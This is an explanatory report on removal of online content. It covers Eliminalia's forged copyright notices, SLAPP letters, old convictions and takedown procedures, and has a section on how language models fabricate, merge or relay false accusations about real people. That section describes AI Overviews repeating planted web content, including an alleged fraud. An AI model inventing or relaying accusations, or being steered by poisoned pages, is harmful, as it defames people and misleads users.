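Daniel Sánchez, a journalist at the small Mexican news site Página 66, lost an article this way. In January 2018, he published an investigation of a video surveillance company that a state governor had hired. Supposed lawyers called and texted him to ask for its removal. Later he got an email, signed by the "Compliance Department" of the European Union, accusing him of breaking European data protection law. Then somebody sent a copyright notice to the site's American host, Digital Ocean, with a link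 to a backdated copy of the article under another author's name. Digital Ocean ordered him to remove the article or lose the site. His appeal failed, and he removed it. He would have had to go to court in Arizona to get it restored, which he could not afford.

The story comes from *The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023), which draws on nearly 50,000 leaked documents from Eliminalia, a reputation firm in Barcelona. The surveillance company's parent had paid Eliminalia more than €12,000 to get rid of 13 articles, including the one by Sánchez. The man named on the copyright notice said someone had used his name without his knowledge.

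Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit that hosts independent media, received an email from a "Raul Soto" who claimed to represent the European Commission, and traced it to an Eliminalia employee in Ukraine using a false name. Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered* reports that Eliminalia had been backdating copied articles since at least 2017. Qurium eventually identified 622 fake news sites that the firm appeared to use. Some carried flattering stories about imaginary people with the same names as clients. People who searched for one pilot, whom the authorities had accused of working with drug cartels, found stories about an invented chihuahua expert. The authorities later dropped all charges against the pilot, who told reporters he had hired Eliminalia over a false complaint. He may have had a good reason to want help, but the fake stories still misled people who searched for him.

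OCCRP's *Eliminalia* (2023) counts more than 1,400 clients in the files. Some were ordinary people who had been attacked online, and hundreds had been accused or convicted of crimes such as fraud, drug trafficking and sexual assault. Eliminalia's lawyers accused the reporters of bias and refused to answer questions that they said concerned business secrets. The firm changed its name shortly before the articles appeared.

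The technique has since become cheaper. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) found dozens of freelancers offering copyright takedowns for as little as €20 a request. Waugh's own publication, Press Gazette, published two critical articles about a casino marketing company that Google removed from its search results after copyright complaints. One complaint falsely claimed that the article copied a Reddit post, which was about a different subject. Google restored both articles within days but never told Press Gazette that it had removed them.

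Waugh cites an estimate that Google has 100 reviewers for more than a million copyright requests a day. If they checked each one by hand, they would have about three seconds per request in an eight-hour shift. Google says that the vast majority of its copyright removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. Even if that is true, there could still be a great many false requests. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, said that a business might automatically send 1,000 claims and be happy if 10 succeeded.

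OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (August 2026) described a seller who seemed willing to take money from both sides. YouTube had removed the channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, after copyright claims against three videos. A Monitori reporter posed as a customer and contacted one of the claimants, who said his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000 for this. When she identified herself, he offered to withdraw his claims for $380 per video. YouTube later restored the channel.

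### Lawyers' letters that claim too much

A lawyer can pressure a critic without forging anything. Most people who receive a lawyer's letter can't tell whether its libel claim is strong or whether they have to keep the letter secret. Campaigners use the term SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation") for a lawsuit or threat meant to silence criticism rather than to win.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice on SLAPPs in November 2022. It warned solicitors against pursuing claims without merit, sending intimidating threats, and marking letters "confidential" or "without prejudice" when the label does not apply. "Without prejudice" properly applies to a letter that makes a genuine attempt to settle a dispute, and the other side can't normally use such a letter as evidence in court.

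The SRA has had little success in enforcing this view. Its best-known case concerned an email that Ashley Hurst, the Chancellor of the Exchequer's solicitor, sent in July 2022. Dan Neidle, a tax lawyer, had accused the Chancellor of lying about his tax affairs, and Hurst considered this defamatory. The High Court's *Hurst v SRA* (2026) quotes their first messages. Hurst asked for a phone call, Neidle told him to put it in writing, and Hurst replied, "Trying to avoid that." He then sent the email, headed "Confidential & Without Prejudice", and asserted that Neidle could not publish it.

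According to BCLP's *Without prejudice, confidentiality and professional standards*, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (SDT) decided that the labels were misleading because the email was not a genuine attempt to negotiate and contained nothing confidential. It fined Hurst £50,000. In January 2026, the High Court overturned the decision in full, finding it poorly reasoned, wrong in law and unfair. In *Hurst v SRA*, Nash welcomes the ruling because solicitors had feared punishment simply for using "without prejudice" letters to tell opponents to stop. In Legal Futures' *Lawyers back High Court decision on Zahawi solicitor*, Neidle warned that libel lawyers might go back to claiming that nobody may publish their threats.

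A second case concerned how far lawyers must answer for their clients. In April 2017, Claire Gill of the law firm Carter-Ruck, acting for OneCoin, sent a letter to a victim who was trying to warn others. OneCoin was a cryptocurrency scheme that turned out to be a multibillion-dollar fraud, and prominent OneCoin resellers later appeared among Eliminalia's clients. The SRA argued that Gill had threatened a lawsuit her client did not intend to pursue, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Legal regulator to foot hefty bill for pursuing Carter-Ruck partner* (2026). The SDT had already found that OneCoin hired the firm "in furtherance of fraud", as Legal Futures' *SDT* reported.

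That finding concerned the client's purpose, but in December 2025 the SDT dismissed the case against Gill without a full hearing. Fountain Court's *Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal dismisses SLAPPs test case* (2025) reports that the tribunal considered the letter a legitimate attempt to protect a client's reputation, and thought it wrong to blame a solicitor for a fraud she did not know about. The SRA appealed, then withdrew and agreed to pay Gill's costs in July 2026, according to 5RB's *SRA Withdraws Appeal Against Carter-Ruck Partner and Agrees to Pay Costs*. The SRA also lost a third case, against the media lawyer Chris Hutchings (Legal Futures, *SRA fails with two high-profile SLAPPs prosecutions*).

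There is a good argument for the Gill decision. If lawyers had to answer for every client who later proved to be lying, honest clients with unpopular cases would struggle to find a lawyer. But the OneCoin letter came from a respected firm acting on false instructions, and the person who received it was telling the truth, so a recipient can't treat a lawyer's letterhead as evidence that somebody has checked the facts.

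### The lines people draw

Firms, professional bodies and regulators have no single code for removal work. Five rules come up repeatedly, in their statements or in the reaction to scandals:

- Ask only for the removal of what is false or unlawful. Eliminalia advertised the removal of "unwanted and erroneous information", and the word "unwanted" covers almost anything.
- State truthfully who is asking and why. The Public Relations Society of America's code tells members to reveal whose interests they represent, and English solicitors must not mislead anyone in their professional work.
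- Don't profit from harm you helped to cause. Smith calls it a conflict of interest for a reputation firm to pay the sites that attack its clients, and wants firms to disclose any such arrangement.
- Refuse some clients. Eliminalia's founder told an interviewer that the firm had entered Mexico because countries with more corruption offered more business.
- Leave a record of the request, so that others can check it later.

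Firms disagree in good faith about some of these rules. Smith urges firms to try everything else before paying an attack site, but would accept paying if the client understands the risks and still wants to. A few hundred dollars might end that client's distress, but the payment harms the people the site attacks next, who have no say in the decision.

A public record can draw attention to the very accusation someone wants to remove, but secrecy helps the frauds even more. According to Waugh, Google makes its copyright notices public while Meta does not, so a false notice to Facebook or Instagram is harder for outsiders to find. Someone evidently thought the public record of the frauds was worth suppressing, because Google later received false copyright notices against both Levy's court filing about the Rhode Island case and Volokh's article on the frauds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Attempt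 to Vanish from Google Searches Materials* reproduces the first of these notices, whose sender gave the name "Muhammad Sith".

The deceptions that have been punished are mostly the clearest ones, such as hacking a database or forging a judge's order. Courtney Radsch, who studies media and technology policy, told Waugh that filing a false copyright claim is a felony, but that as far as she could tell nobody had enforced that law against people who target journalists.

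### True but old

People acting in good faith disagree most about the rule against removing true information. Smith has "huge sympathy" for people who did something wrong, dealt with it and changed. They need to find work and form relationships, and an old arrest may be the first thing a stranger learns about them. A police photograph can stay on dozens of sites even after prosecutors drop the charges or a jury acquits. The photograph is genuine, but a reader who doesn't know the outcome will probably draw the wrong conclusion.

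Search results can do serious damage. Hill interviewed a woman who spent months applying for jobs without an offer while attacks on her filled the results for her name. She then applied under her maiden name and quickly got three interviews and two offers. This is one person's experience, and the attacks came from a smear campaign, but employers may react similarly to an old conviction. Even Eliminalia began with a sympathetic case, according to its founder, who wrote that he had wanted to remove stories about the sexual abuse he suffered as a child.

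The argument for keeping old articles public is that somebody may need the information. Tena Prelec, an Oxford researcher quoted by OCCRP, points out that a bank checking a new customer may miss a history of money laundering if the articles no longer come up in searches. The person who wants an article removed and the firm they pay are both badly placed to judge whether others still need it. Eliminalia invoked privacy and second chances for convicted traffickers as well as for people with trivial embarrassments.

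American law gives people less scope than European law to have old information delisted. American courts can expunge a conviction by sealing or destroying the official file, and people sometimes send these orders to Google or to newspapers. Techdirt's *Aspiring actor forges court order to delist content, gets busted* (2017) argues that expungement covers only government records and gives no power over the press. Volokh believes Google does not act on such orders, though some newspapers might.

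The dispute is easier to resolve when there are options besides deletion. If a newspaper accurately reports that inspectors closed Maria Lind's restaurant last month because of mice, diners have a good reason to know. If the closure happened 15 years ago, the paper could add that she reopened a week later and has passed every inspection since, or keep the story in its archive but out of searches for her name. Since 2021, The Boston Globe has let people ask it to update or anonymise old stories about them.

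An added line works particularly well for dropped charges, because it gives readers the fact they were missing. It does less for someone with an old conviction that the newspaper reported accurately and in full. In that case, the two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about how long strangers should be able to find the conviction by searching the person's name.

Forgery is also a problem with expungement orders, because a newspaper can't check whether an order is real if the court has sealed or destroyed the file. Volokh suggests that courts that seal these orders should let recipients confirm that a copy matches the original. A newspaper that confirmed an order was genuine would still have to decide what to do about the article.

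## Why language models invent accusations about real people

A language model can produce an accusation that no person wrote, whereas every post on a complaint site has a human author, even if nobody can find them. How this happens depends partly on how developers train the model and partly on what it retrieves when somebody asks about a name.

### From a likely sentence to a false accusation

In the first stage of training, a model learns which text is likely to follow which. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this leads to false statements even if everything in the training text is true. (Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.) Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If the training text rarely mentions somebody's birthday, the model may have learned only that the answer should look like a date. The researchers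 asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The paper also estimates how often this should happen, using an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the log is roughly 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, which they tend to do at that stage. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many texts mention it, but the risk is greater for people who appear in only a few.

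Unlike a birthday, a criminal record is something most people don't have, so a model that guesses sensibly should rarely mention a conviction unprompted. But a question that takes a conviction for granted probably makes a false answer more likely, because in ordinary text the words "Maria Lind was convicted of" nearly always come before the name of a crime. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, warned that asking a model about allegations against any individual could produce a convincing false story with invented quotations and newspaper articles.

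Developers then train the model further, partly so that it will decline questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. Of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

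"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in their instructions. Suppose a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost nine, and "I don't know" scored zero. Guessing would then raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 90% likely to be right. At 50%, a guess would lose four points on average. This change would probably help, but public tests can't be the only reason models guess, since developers also decide what to reward in their own training.

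A model needs some way to separate names it has facts about from names it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one inside Google's small Gemma 2 models by asking about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate signals, they found some signals that were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones.

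The researchers then changed the strength of these signals. When they boosted the "unknown" signal in the smallest model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. When they boosted the "known" signal while asking about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model stopped declining and invented an answer. The effects were weaker in two larger models, and the experiments didn't involve accusations. They still suggest how a model trained to decline could make a false accusation. The signal reflects whether the model recognises a name, and a model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants.

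### Four routes to the same false sentence

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a court convicted Maria Lind, the hypothetical restaurant owner, of fraud. The statement is false, and it could have arisen in four ways:

- Pure fabrication: no document anywhere connects Lind with fraud.
- Merging: the court convicted another woman with the same name.
- Misreading: a newspaper reported that Lind's evidence helped convict a supplier, and the system gave her the supplier's role.
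- Relaying: a blogger falsely wrote that the court had convicted Lind, and the system repeated the blogger's claim accurately.

While Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, was writing his paper with Henderson and Hashimoto, ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that a court had found him liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model associated his name with trade secrets because he has written academic articles about them. If so, the model had learned a real connection between Lemley and the subject and made up a likely story around it. They also point out that such false reports read just like true ones, because the model imitates everything a real report would contain, including quotations from reputable sources.

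The best-known case of merging involves two men with almost the same name. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran and businessman who teaches at an aeronautical university and calls himself "The Aerospace Professor". Jeffrey Leon Battle was convicted of trying to join the Taliban shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2023, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, Microsoft's search engine Bing put facts about both men into one paragraph. It joined them with the words "However, Battle was sentenced", so a reader would naturally conclude that the professor was the convicted man.

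Volokh knew of no other website that connected the two men. The facts about each man were accurate, but the connection was false. *AI & Your Business* (2024), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, calls this "libel-by-juxtaposition". Battle sued Microsoft, and the section on liability in the United States covers the outcome.

Language models still merge facts about different people. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes a case in which the Regional Court of Aachen in Germany ordered Google, on 24 September 2026, to stop spreading three versions of an answer about a local doctor. When people searched for the reason he left his post, Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of its search engine, gave a serious criminal allegation based on facts about another man.

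A language model that misreads a story can reverse a person's role in it. Binns and Edwards recount that ChatGPT falsely named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. In a more recent case, James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. He alleges that one falsely stated, "according to Wikipedia", that he was serving a life sentence, though the Wikipedia article did not say so (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)). A television series dramatised Keene's story, and the system may have attributed to him the sentence of a criminal who appears in it, but this is a guess.

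A harmless example shows the same kind of error more clearly. Someone asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but stated there was no record of his induction. The case appears in the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 reprint of a New York Times report.

The report also gives an example of relaying. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post about an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that he claimed to have won. A day later, Google's AI listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory. Google's spokesman replied that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't really make.

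People have apparently used the trick for fraud. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used false material in AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of them. In both examples the false claims flattered the person described, but a false accusation on a web page could reach users in the same way.

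### What retrieval fixes and what it adds

Retrieval should reduce pure fabrication, because the model no longer has to guess at facts missing from its training. *ADAM* (2025) tested this by fetching facts from a structured database before models answered questions about people's lives. The models made fewer things up, and the improvement was greatest for lesser-known people, whom models are most likely to guess about.

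Google's products show a similar difference. According to the Miami Herald, in Google's own tests, its Gemini 3 model gave incorrect information 28% of the time on its own. In an outside test, AI Overviews, which use the same model with search, gave wrong answers about 9% of the time. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough.

But retrieval can also lead a model to merge different people. A search for a name returns pages that contain the name, whoever they are about. A traditional results page lists them separately, so the reader can see that the professor and the convicted man are two different Battles. A language model combines the pages into connected prose about "Battle", which implies that they all describe one person.

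Researchers were studying this problem before the current generation of systems. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 names shared by several people or things on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average, and showed that models could combine true facts about different people into one biography. *AmbigDocs* (2024) gave models documents about different subjects with the same name, and defined a "merged answer" as one that combines facts about several of them without indicating which fact belongs to which subject. These tests no longer show how often models make the mistake, but the Aachen case involved the same kind of confusion.

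The database in *ADAM* was much tidier than the web. Its designers built it partly to distinguish people with similar names, which a general search engine can't always do. Retrieval also gives a model more pages to misread. A misreading may be more convincing than a pure fabrication, because the answer comes with a link to a real and reputable page. Relaying also gets easier when a system can pick up a blog post within a day of its publication.

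### How often AI search summaries go beyond their sources

The largest recent measurement is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. They used another language model to split the overviews into single factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages cited in the overview. Two people checked a sample of 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 98.

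Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked proper support. For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. The contradicted claims amount to about one for every three overviews. Better sources would not necessarily help, because the researchers found little relationship between the quality of the cited sites and how accurately the overviews reported them.

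The 11% figure is probably too high, because the researchers couldn't read cited pages on social media and weather pages often changed before they could be saved. Even if the social media pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, about 5.3% of claims would still lack support.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Oumi, a startup that builds tools for detecting hallucinations, ran the study at the request of The New York Times. Oumi used SimpleQA, a collection of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions, and could assess 1,609 overviews. About 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Of 4,876 individual claims, 33% lacked support.

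The two studies disagree partly because Oumi applied a stricter test. It compared claims only with the passage Google highlighted on each cited page, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page. Oumi's questions were also harder than typical searches. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people look up. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on Google's own corrected version, but this doesn't address the objection about typical searches. For ordinary use, the 11% figure is probably the better guide.

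Older figures were worse. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation of models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of the statements lacked full support from the cited sources. That range is out of date, and differences in method make it hard to tell how much of the drop is real improvement.

These percentages don't measure how often the systems libel people, because neither study counted false statements about people separately and an unsupported claim can be true. Checking claims against cited sources can also miss false accusations. If a system accurately repeats a blogger's lie, the cited page supports the claim. A biography that merges two people might also pass, since a page about the convicted Battle does report that "Battle" went to prison. These checks mainly detect pure fabrication and misreading, so the rate of false statements about people with common names could be higher than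 the studies suggest.

### A statement with no fixed address

Relaying is the only one of the four routes that involves a false page somebody could correct or delete. In Battle's case, the pages about both men were accurate. Removing either would have deprived readers of true information without fixing the system that combined them. If Wikipedia's article never contained the false claim, as Keene alleges, Wikipedia could do nothing for him.

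The false statement may not appear when somebody checks for it. The Miami Herald reports that Google's system can write a new answer for each search, so the same question can produce a right answer and a wrong one seconds apart. The Volokh Conspiracy wrote that people searching for Battle saw the merged paragraph "at least sometimes". If an accusation appears in one answer out of 20, a developer's employee who tries the question once will probably see nothing wrong. The section on correction explains how developers can test whether an error is gone.

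Small changes in the wording of a search can also affect whether it produces an AI-written answer. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced an AI Overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. A search for "Maria Lind" may therefore return a list of links, while "Why did Maria Lind close her restaurant?" may return a newly written paragraph. In the Aachen case, the allegation appeared when people asked why the doctor had left, and the court had to deal with three versions of it.

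Bot Mutiny describes a similar problem in Keene's complaint. He alleges that Google made false statements about him in May 2025 and was still making them in late September 2026, long after he says he notified the company. The wording changed. One version cited Wikipedia, another added the town where he was supposedly in prison, and a question about his net worth allegedly produced a statement that the name referred to a criminal. A filter that blocked one of these sentences would have let the others through.

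The only record of an answer may be a screenshot on the user's phone. The developer may have a log of the conversation, but the person the answer describes normally can't see it and may never learn that the conversation took place.

The system also changes over time, and an update can remove an error without anyone having dealt with the complaint. ChatGPT 3.5 made the false statement about Lemley, but version 4.0 did not. When Robert Starbuck, the activist who also sued Google, sued Meta over false statements by its AI, a Meta spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "already released updates" to improve its models.

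Starbuck's later lawsuit against Google alleges that the falsehoods about him became "exponentially more outrageous" over time, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes that they also seem to have been largely different from the ones Meta's AI produced. Getting one developer to fix its system therefore gives no protection against falsehoods from another's.

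Oumi's study includes a small example of an update with mixed effects. On the 158 questions Oumi could compare across versions, the share of wrong answers fell from 11% to 6% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of overviews that answered correctly while including an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Battle asked in a lawsuit for the false information to disappear from Bing's results "in perpetuity", according to the research project Knowing Machines. A developer that keeps replacing its models would find that much harder to promise than a host, which can come close to promising it for a deleted post.

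A user may also post the generated accusation on a website, where it becomes an ordinary libel with an author and a host, and another AI system may retrieve and repeat it. Binns and Edwards point out that a court order against such a website would not stop the original model from producing the same words in response to other prompts.

A purely fabricated accusation is in one respect easier to deal with than a post, because stopping a system from inventing a conviction silences nobody and readers lose only a falsehood. A review site that deletes the waiter's claim that Lind kept the staff's tips silences someone who may be telling the truth. Merging and misreading are nearly as simple to deal with, provided the developer removes the false connection and leaves the facts about the other person alone. Relayed statements are harder, because somebody outside the company wrote the accusation and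 may be able to prove it.

A developer therefore needs to find out how a statement arose before it can tell whether anyone else's speech is at stake. The links under an answer don't always help. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, identified 24,060 statements but could score only about half against a cited page. For the rest, Google had given no citation, or the researchers couldn't recover enough of the cited pages to decide. In one case they could settle, an overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

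## How complaints are checked before anything is removed

A host that receives a libel complaint can rarely find out whether the disputed statement is true, such as the waiter's claim that Maria Lind kept the staff's tips. Lawmakers have therefore mostly asked hosts to check paperwork and left the facts to the courts. Lawmakers still have to decide who loses when neither side proves its case, and the laws differ widely on this.

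### Who has to prove what

The American copyright procedure dates from 1998. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the sender of a notice must identify the copyrighted work and the offending material, give contact details, and state a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. The host then promptly removes the material and notifies the uploader. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the host must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the original sender reports having sued.

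The user takes on more risk than the sender. Under penalty of perjury, the sender swears only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. A user who contests the removal must swear, also under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith it was a mistake. They must also give their name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. A sender who wrongly claims infringement is liable for damages and legal fees only if they knew the claim was false. Even if the user replies within an hour, the material stays down for at least ten business days, which is a long time for a news story.

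Section 5 of the UK's Defamation Act 2013 gives website operators a defence against libel claims over what their users post. If the complainant can't identify the user who posted the statement well enough to sue, an operator that receives a complaint keeps the defence by following the *Defamation (Operators of Websites) Regulations 2013*. The complainant must explain what they take the statement to mean and which parts they believe are factually wrong or are opinions without factual support, but they don't have to attach any evidence.

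The operator then has 48 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays, to forward the complaint to the author. The author has until the end of the fifth day after that to answer. An author who wants the statement to stay up must give the operator their full name and postal address, which the operator may pass on only with the author's consent or under a court order. The statement then stays up, and the complainant has to go to court to take the complaint further. If the author doesn't answer, gives an obviously false address, or can't be reached by private message, the operator has to remove the statement within 48 hours. When the same author posts substantially the same accusation again after two such removals, the operator removes it on the next complaint without asking the author.

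The operator never considers whether the statement is true. If Lind's waiter gives his name and address, his post stays up even if he is lying. If he doesn't give them, because he is on holiday that week or afraid that Lind will find out who he is, the post comes down even if she did keep the tips. The UK government's guidance says that operators don't have to follow the procedure, and that it doesn't cover search engines.

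The EU's Digital Services Act requires more of the host. Under Article 16, a notice should contain a substantiated explanation of why the material is illegal, its exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The notice gives the host legal knowledge of the material only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Lind's documented letter about the tax fraud story would probably meet this test, but a bare denial that she kept the tips probably would not, because the host could judge it only by deciding whom to believe.

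The host must acknowledge the notice, decide "in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender the result. If it removes something, it must give the author a statement of reasons. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also give both sides at least six months to appeal internally for free. They may not decide these appeals by automated means alone. After that, either side can go to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding.

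Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process* that some hosts used to limit their workload by capping the number of notices they would accept from one account or internet address. The Act forbids this and instead tries to improve the quality of notices by giving priority to "trusted flaggers", organisations with a record of accurate complaints. Under the older rules, hosts had to treat careful and reckless senders alike, so frequent senders did better by sending more notices than by checking them. Lawyers still disagree about what the duty to decide diligently involves. One open question, raised in *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements under Art. 16(6)*, is whether every notice triggers the duty or only those sent through the host's official form. The answer affects anyone who complains by lawyer's letter instead.

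A fourth procedure has been proposed but not adopted. *Defusing a Google Bomb* (Horowitz, 2007) proposed extending the copyright system to anonymous libel in search results. Horowitz, then a Harvard law student, was responding to a message board whose attacks on named law students appeared when employers searched for those students. A person who claimed to be a victim would send the search engine a notice under penalty of perjury, and the search engine would have to delist the page. The author could get it relisted by giving up anonymity and swearing that the statement was true. The post would stay on the message board.

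Horowitz considered it an advantage that nobody would have to evaluate the truth. Both sides would have to put their reputations behind their words, and anyone who refused would lose. He admitted that copyright counter-notices were "almost unheard of", but blamed this on the imbalance between large copyright holders and ordinary users, and expected libel disputes to be more equal. That seems optimistic, because an anonymous poster would risk losing their anonymity, a risk that someone who uploads a film clip often doesn't face. Horowitz argued that named sources would pick up a whistleblower's information if it was important enough. This may be true of a national scandal, but few newspapers will investigate a waiter's tips.

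| Procedure | What the complainant has to state | What the author has to do | If the author is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright notice | Good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and authority to act (on pain of perjury) | Swear that the removal was a mistake, give name and address, accept a court's jurisdiction | The material stays down |
| UK, section 5 | Which parts are wrong, and that the author can't be identified well enough to sue | Give the operator a name and address within five days | The statement comes down |
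| EU, Article 16 | A substantiated explanation of the illegality, in good faith | Nothing beforehand, but can appeal a removal | The host decides on the notice |
| Horowitz's proposal | That the page is defamatory (on pain of perjury) | Give up anonymity and swear that the statement is true | The page stays out of search results |

### What happened when researchers sent false complaints

In 2003, three Oxford researchers put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which had long been out of copyright, on two websites, one with a British internet provider and one with an American provider. The page opened by saying that the text was freely available. *How Liberty was lost on the internet* (Ahlert, 2004) describes how the researchers then posed as the nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation and complained of copyright infringement from a free email account. The British provider took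 the page down a day later, according to EDRi's *Study* (2004). After the third email, the American provider said it would act only if the complainant made the statements required by law, under penalty of perjury, and the researchers went no further.

A comparison of two websites can't establish that the difference in law caused the difference in treatment. The American provider apparently hadn't looked at the page either, and might have removed it if the researchers had typed the required phrase. A perjury warning mainly deters people who are unwilling to commit perjury, and academics are probably less willing to do so than people who forge court orders.

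In *The Multatuli Project*, Nas (2004) ran a larger version for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The group uploaded an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli to ten providers. The first line gave the date, and the last line said the work was in the public domain. A "legal adviser" to an invented society then emailed the providers from a Hotmail address to claim the copyright. Seven of the ten providers removed the text.

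One provider took the page down within three hours and told the complainant that it normally required written proof but had made an exception. Another sent him its customer's address, telephone number and year of birth, which he hadn't asked for. Two providers sent him a detailed questionnaire. He filled it in without adding any new argument and gave the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall as his own. Both providers then told their customer to remove the page within 48 hours.

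Three providers left the text up. One never dealt with the complaint, and another refused because it couldn't verify that the society existed. Only the third, XS4ALL, showed any sign of having read the page, and it had a lawyer point out when Multatuli had died. A form on its own added little protection, because two of the three providers that used one never checked the answers.

Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, tested seven prominent online services by sending them deliberately defective notices under Indian rules that gave them 36 hours to act. Six removed more than the law required. One notice told a search engine that three websites encouraged gambling, without identifying any particular page. The search engine's lawyers replied that the rules didn't apply to search engines, but it still removed every page of the three sites, each of which had more than 2,000 pages in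 the search engine's index. One of the sites only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. Dara contacted the three site owners, and the only one who answered said nobody had told him about the complaint or the removal.

Another of Dara's notices, closer to libel, described a reader's comment under a news article as hateful and "defamatory", among other things. The comment condemned violence in a campaign for a new Indian state and called the campaign's leaders selfish and short-sighted, which is ordinary political criticism. Dara concluded that even services with competent lawyers tended to spend the lawyers' time on the content that mattered most commercially, which seldom includes readers' comments.

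These experiments are small and old, and the researchers chose which providers to test. In the Dutch test, the supposed customer never answered the provider, whereas Nas expected that most real customers would reply or take the page down themselves. Most of the notices concerned copyright or gambling. A libel complaint might make a host more careful, because the host knows it can't judge the facts, or less careful, because the complainant sounds more likely to sue. Still, most hosts in these tests missed a problem they could have found by reading a page or checking a phone number. A false complaint about a disputed event would be much harder to spot.

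The tests also measure only one kind of mistake, because nobody sent hosts a well-documented complaint about a real libel to see whether they would ignore it. In a review of such research, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) points out that many of the studies come from people with an interest in protecting free expression, and says data from defamation plaintiffs and others harmed by online content would give a fuller picture. People Woodruff interviewed had written repeatedly to websites and got no reply, which suggests that hosts often ignore legitimate complaints too.

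### Real notices in bulk

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) interviewed people who send and receive copyright notices, then studied real notices rather than inventing their own. The largest part of the work used a sample of about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received over six months in 2013, according to *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, Copyright Evidence's summary of an earlier article on the same data.

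TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reported that about 28% of the requests were questionable. Google acted on 97.5% of all requests. If both figures describe the same requests, Google granted at least 25.5 of the 28 questionable requests in every hundred, or about nine out of ten, even if every request it refused was questionable. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders made more mistakes on average than automated ones. He considered automation a problem mainly because it produced too many notices for people to review properly.

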